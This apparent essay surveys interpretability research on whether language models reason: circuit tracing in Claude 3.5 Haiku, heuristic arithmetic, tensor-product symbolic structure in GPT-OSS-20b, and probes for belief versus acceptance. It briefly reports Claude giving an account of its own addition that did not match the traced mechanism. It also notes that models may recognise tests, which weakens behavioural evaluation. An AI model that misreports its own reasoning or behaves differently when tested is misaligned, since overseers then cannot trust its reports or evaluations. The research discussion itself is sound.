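A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out a task together. Tracing one means following the computation from input to answer instead of looking for a single quantity along the way. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes the method. Researchers build a replacement model, in which simpler components imitate parts of the original while using far fewer active units. These units, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers map which features strengthen or weaken others, then test the map by changing the same features in the original model.

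Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not explain that change. The researchers also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using association and two-step inference at the same time.

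The model's method of addition was mixed as well. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct total. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the routes they had traced.

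*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, attributes arithmetic in other language models to a "bag of heuristics". Many units each respond to a simple numerical pattern, and together they make the right answer more likely. For example, one unit responds to results between 4 and 6, but it raises the probability of "948" and "891" as well as "5", so it would be unreliable by itself.

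A collection of such rules can respond to the right facts, even though nobody would teach it in school. The fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, for example, is part of what makes 95 the right answer, so the method is not just shallow pattern-matching. Unlike carrying, which works for numbers of any length, the collection works only where it has enough rules, so this explanation predicts patches of error in unusual ranges.

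The Anthropic team reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published circuits therefore come from the successes, and they don't show how often the model reasons in two steps instead of taking a shortcut.

### Symbols in a network

Reasoning often depends on how a statement's parts are arranged. "If P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" contain the same symbols but support different conclusions. Neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and it is not obvious how these could preserve the difference. If "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3), adding them gives (3, 4) whether cats chase dogs or dogs chase cats.

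McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had proposed in 1990. Each word also gets a role, such as subject or object, with a vector of its own. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's. If "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" gives (2, 1, 1, 3) for the two nouns, and "dogs chase cats" gives (1, 2, 3, 1). In general, the proposal is that a network represents a structure as

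E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where each f is a word or other symbol, each r is its role, and W and b stretch and shift the result.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of several kinds of network, including seven language models. Their most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's representations of the problem with the output of the equation. On all six tasks, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. The model did worse when they used a version of the equation that ignored roles.

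They also edited single parts of the structure. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the representation of 3 with that of 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model rewrote the sentence as if "polite" had always been there. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

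This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that language models handle only loose associations between words, because when the edits changed the structure, the answers changed to match. But McCoy and colleagues had to propose the roles themselves, and they don't claim to explain how the network builds these representations. Structured representations also aren't enough for good reasoning. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the logic problems right, even though the equation fitted its representations of those problems too.

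### Which mechanisms would count as rational

The modest standard that Millière and Buckner describe requires general procedures instead of stored answers. Blockhead and the direct link from Dallas to Austin fail this standard. The route through Texas meets it, at least for questions of that type, and so does the taxi model's use of its map. Some inner state must depend on a fact that supports the answer, and the answer must change appropriately when that state changes, but the mechanism doesn't need to work in explicit steps.

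Rationality is usually also a matter of what one believes, and an inner state can guide an answer without being a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for beliefs in language models in 2024, which Friedman and Duede summarise:

- Accuracy: the states are mostly true where we would expect the system to know.
- Coherence: they fit together, so that the system does not treat a statement and its negation as both true.
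- Uniformity: they work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: they help to produce what the system does.

The Othello model does well on accuracy and use, but it covers only one subject, so uniformity can't be tested. In general language models, researchers have looked for a pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones. An early probe succeeded on statements such as "Paris is in France" but failed on the same kind of statement with "not" added, which suggests that it had found something other than truth. Later work on larger models found patterns that apply more widely, and altering them could make a model treat a false statement as true. But Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus, partly because some researchers find two patterns where others had looked for one.

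Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world. They take conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation, including that a system's inner states carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour and share the structure of what they represent. They think that language models meet every condition, and they cite the Othello model among their evidence. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

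Even a system that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions might not be rational. It could acquire true, consistent and useful beliefs in training and then ignore any new evidence against them. To count as rational, it would also have to revise its beliefs when the evidence changes.

### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede think that probes can't even establish belief. Their main objection uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately thinking otherwise. An acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with other acceptances and concern any subject, as a belief can, so the two can look much alike in a probe's results. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings,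 while acceptances depend on what is at stake.

Another worry is that probes tend to find whatever concepts the researchers had in mind. A probe trained to detect true statements might instead detect statements that experts widely believe, since the two labels coincide for most statements. Some philosophers also think that a person's beliefs are fragmented, with different settings bringing out different beliefs. If the same is true of AI systems, observing one in a single setting would miss part of what it believes.

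They propose starting with behaviour, observed across many settings. An examiner would vary the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use. They borrow an example from neuroscientists, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

In a study of rhyming by the Anthropic team, Claude already had features active for possible final words before it wrote the second line of a couplet. The philosopher Iwan Williams notes that a word the model doesn't choose, such as "cat", can still influence a line that ends in "hat". He takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice in the way people are committed by their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind while carrying out their first one. The finding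 fits both interpretations, and it would help decide between them to see what the model does in a range of cases where something blocks its first choice.

The objection is right about a probe used once, in one setting, but it is weaker against probes used in varied settings. Suppose a model is advising on whether a lorry may cross a bridge. An examiner could change an inspection report, which is evidence about whether the bridge is safe, and separately change the value of the cargo, which isn't. If a probe's reading for "the bridge is safe" changes with the report but not with the cargo's value, the state behaves like a belief. If the reading changes with the cargo's value, the state looks more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing data for such a test would be a research project in itself, but that is no reason to think it impossible.

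Conversely, behaviour alone can fit more than one explanation of what happens inside a system. The taxi models' failed routes could have come from a bad map or from a good map with a poor sense of position, and Beckmann and colleagues could decide between these only by looking inside the models. Testing a model in varied settings also helps less if the model can recognise tests. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" (quoted in Friedman and Duede). This access lets researchers read every number in a model, but to work out what the numbers mean, they still need to see what the model does when the numbers change.

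The taxi research used both kinds of evidence in turn. It found errors in the model's routes, then found signs in the activations that the position signal was weak, and reduced the errors by strengthening that signal. An examiner could study the flight-booking model in the same way. If the model switches to flight B when a suitcase charge raises the cost of A from £90 to £150, the examiner could look for the activity that represents A's total and change it to £110 without changing the page. A switch back to A would show that the total guides the choice. The examiner could then ask for the shortest flight instead and repeat the edit, which should now make no difference.

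Outsiders can run such experiments only on models with public weights, which is why McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS. For most of the leading commercial models, outsiders have to rely on the models' behaviour and on what the companies choose to publish.
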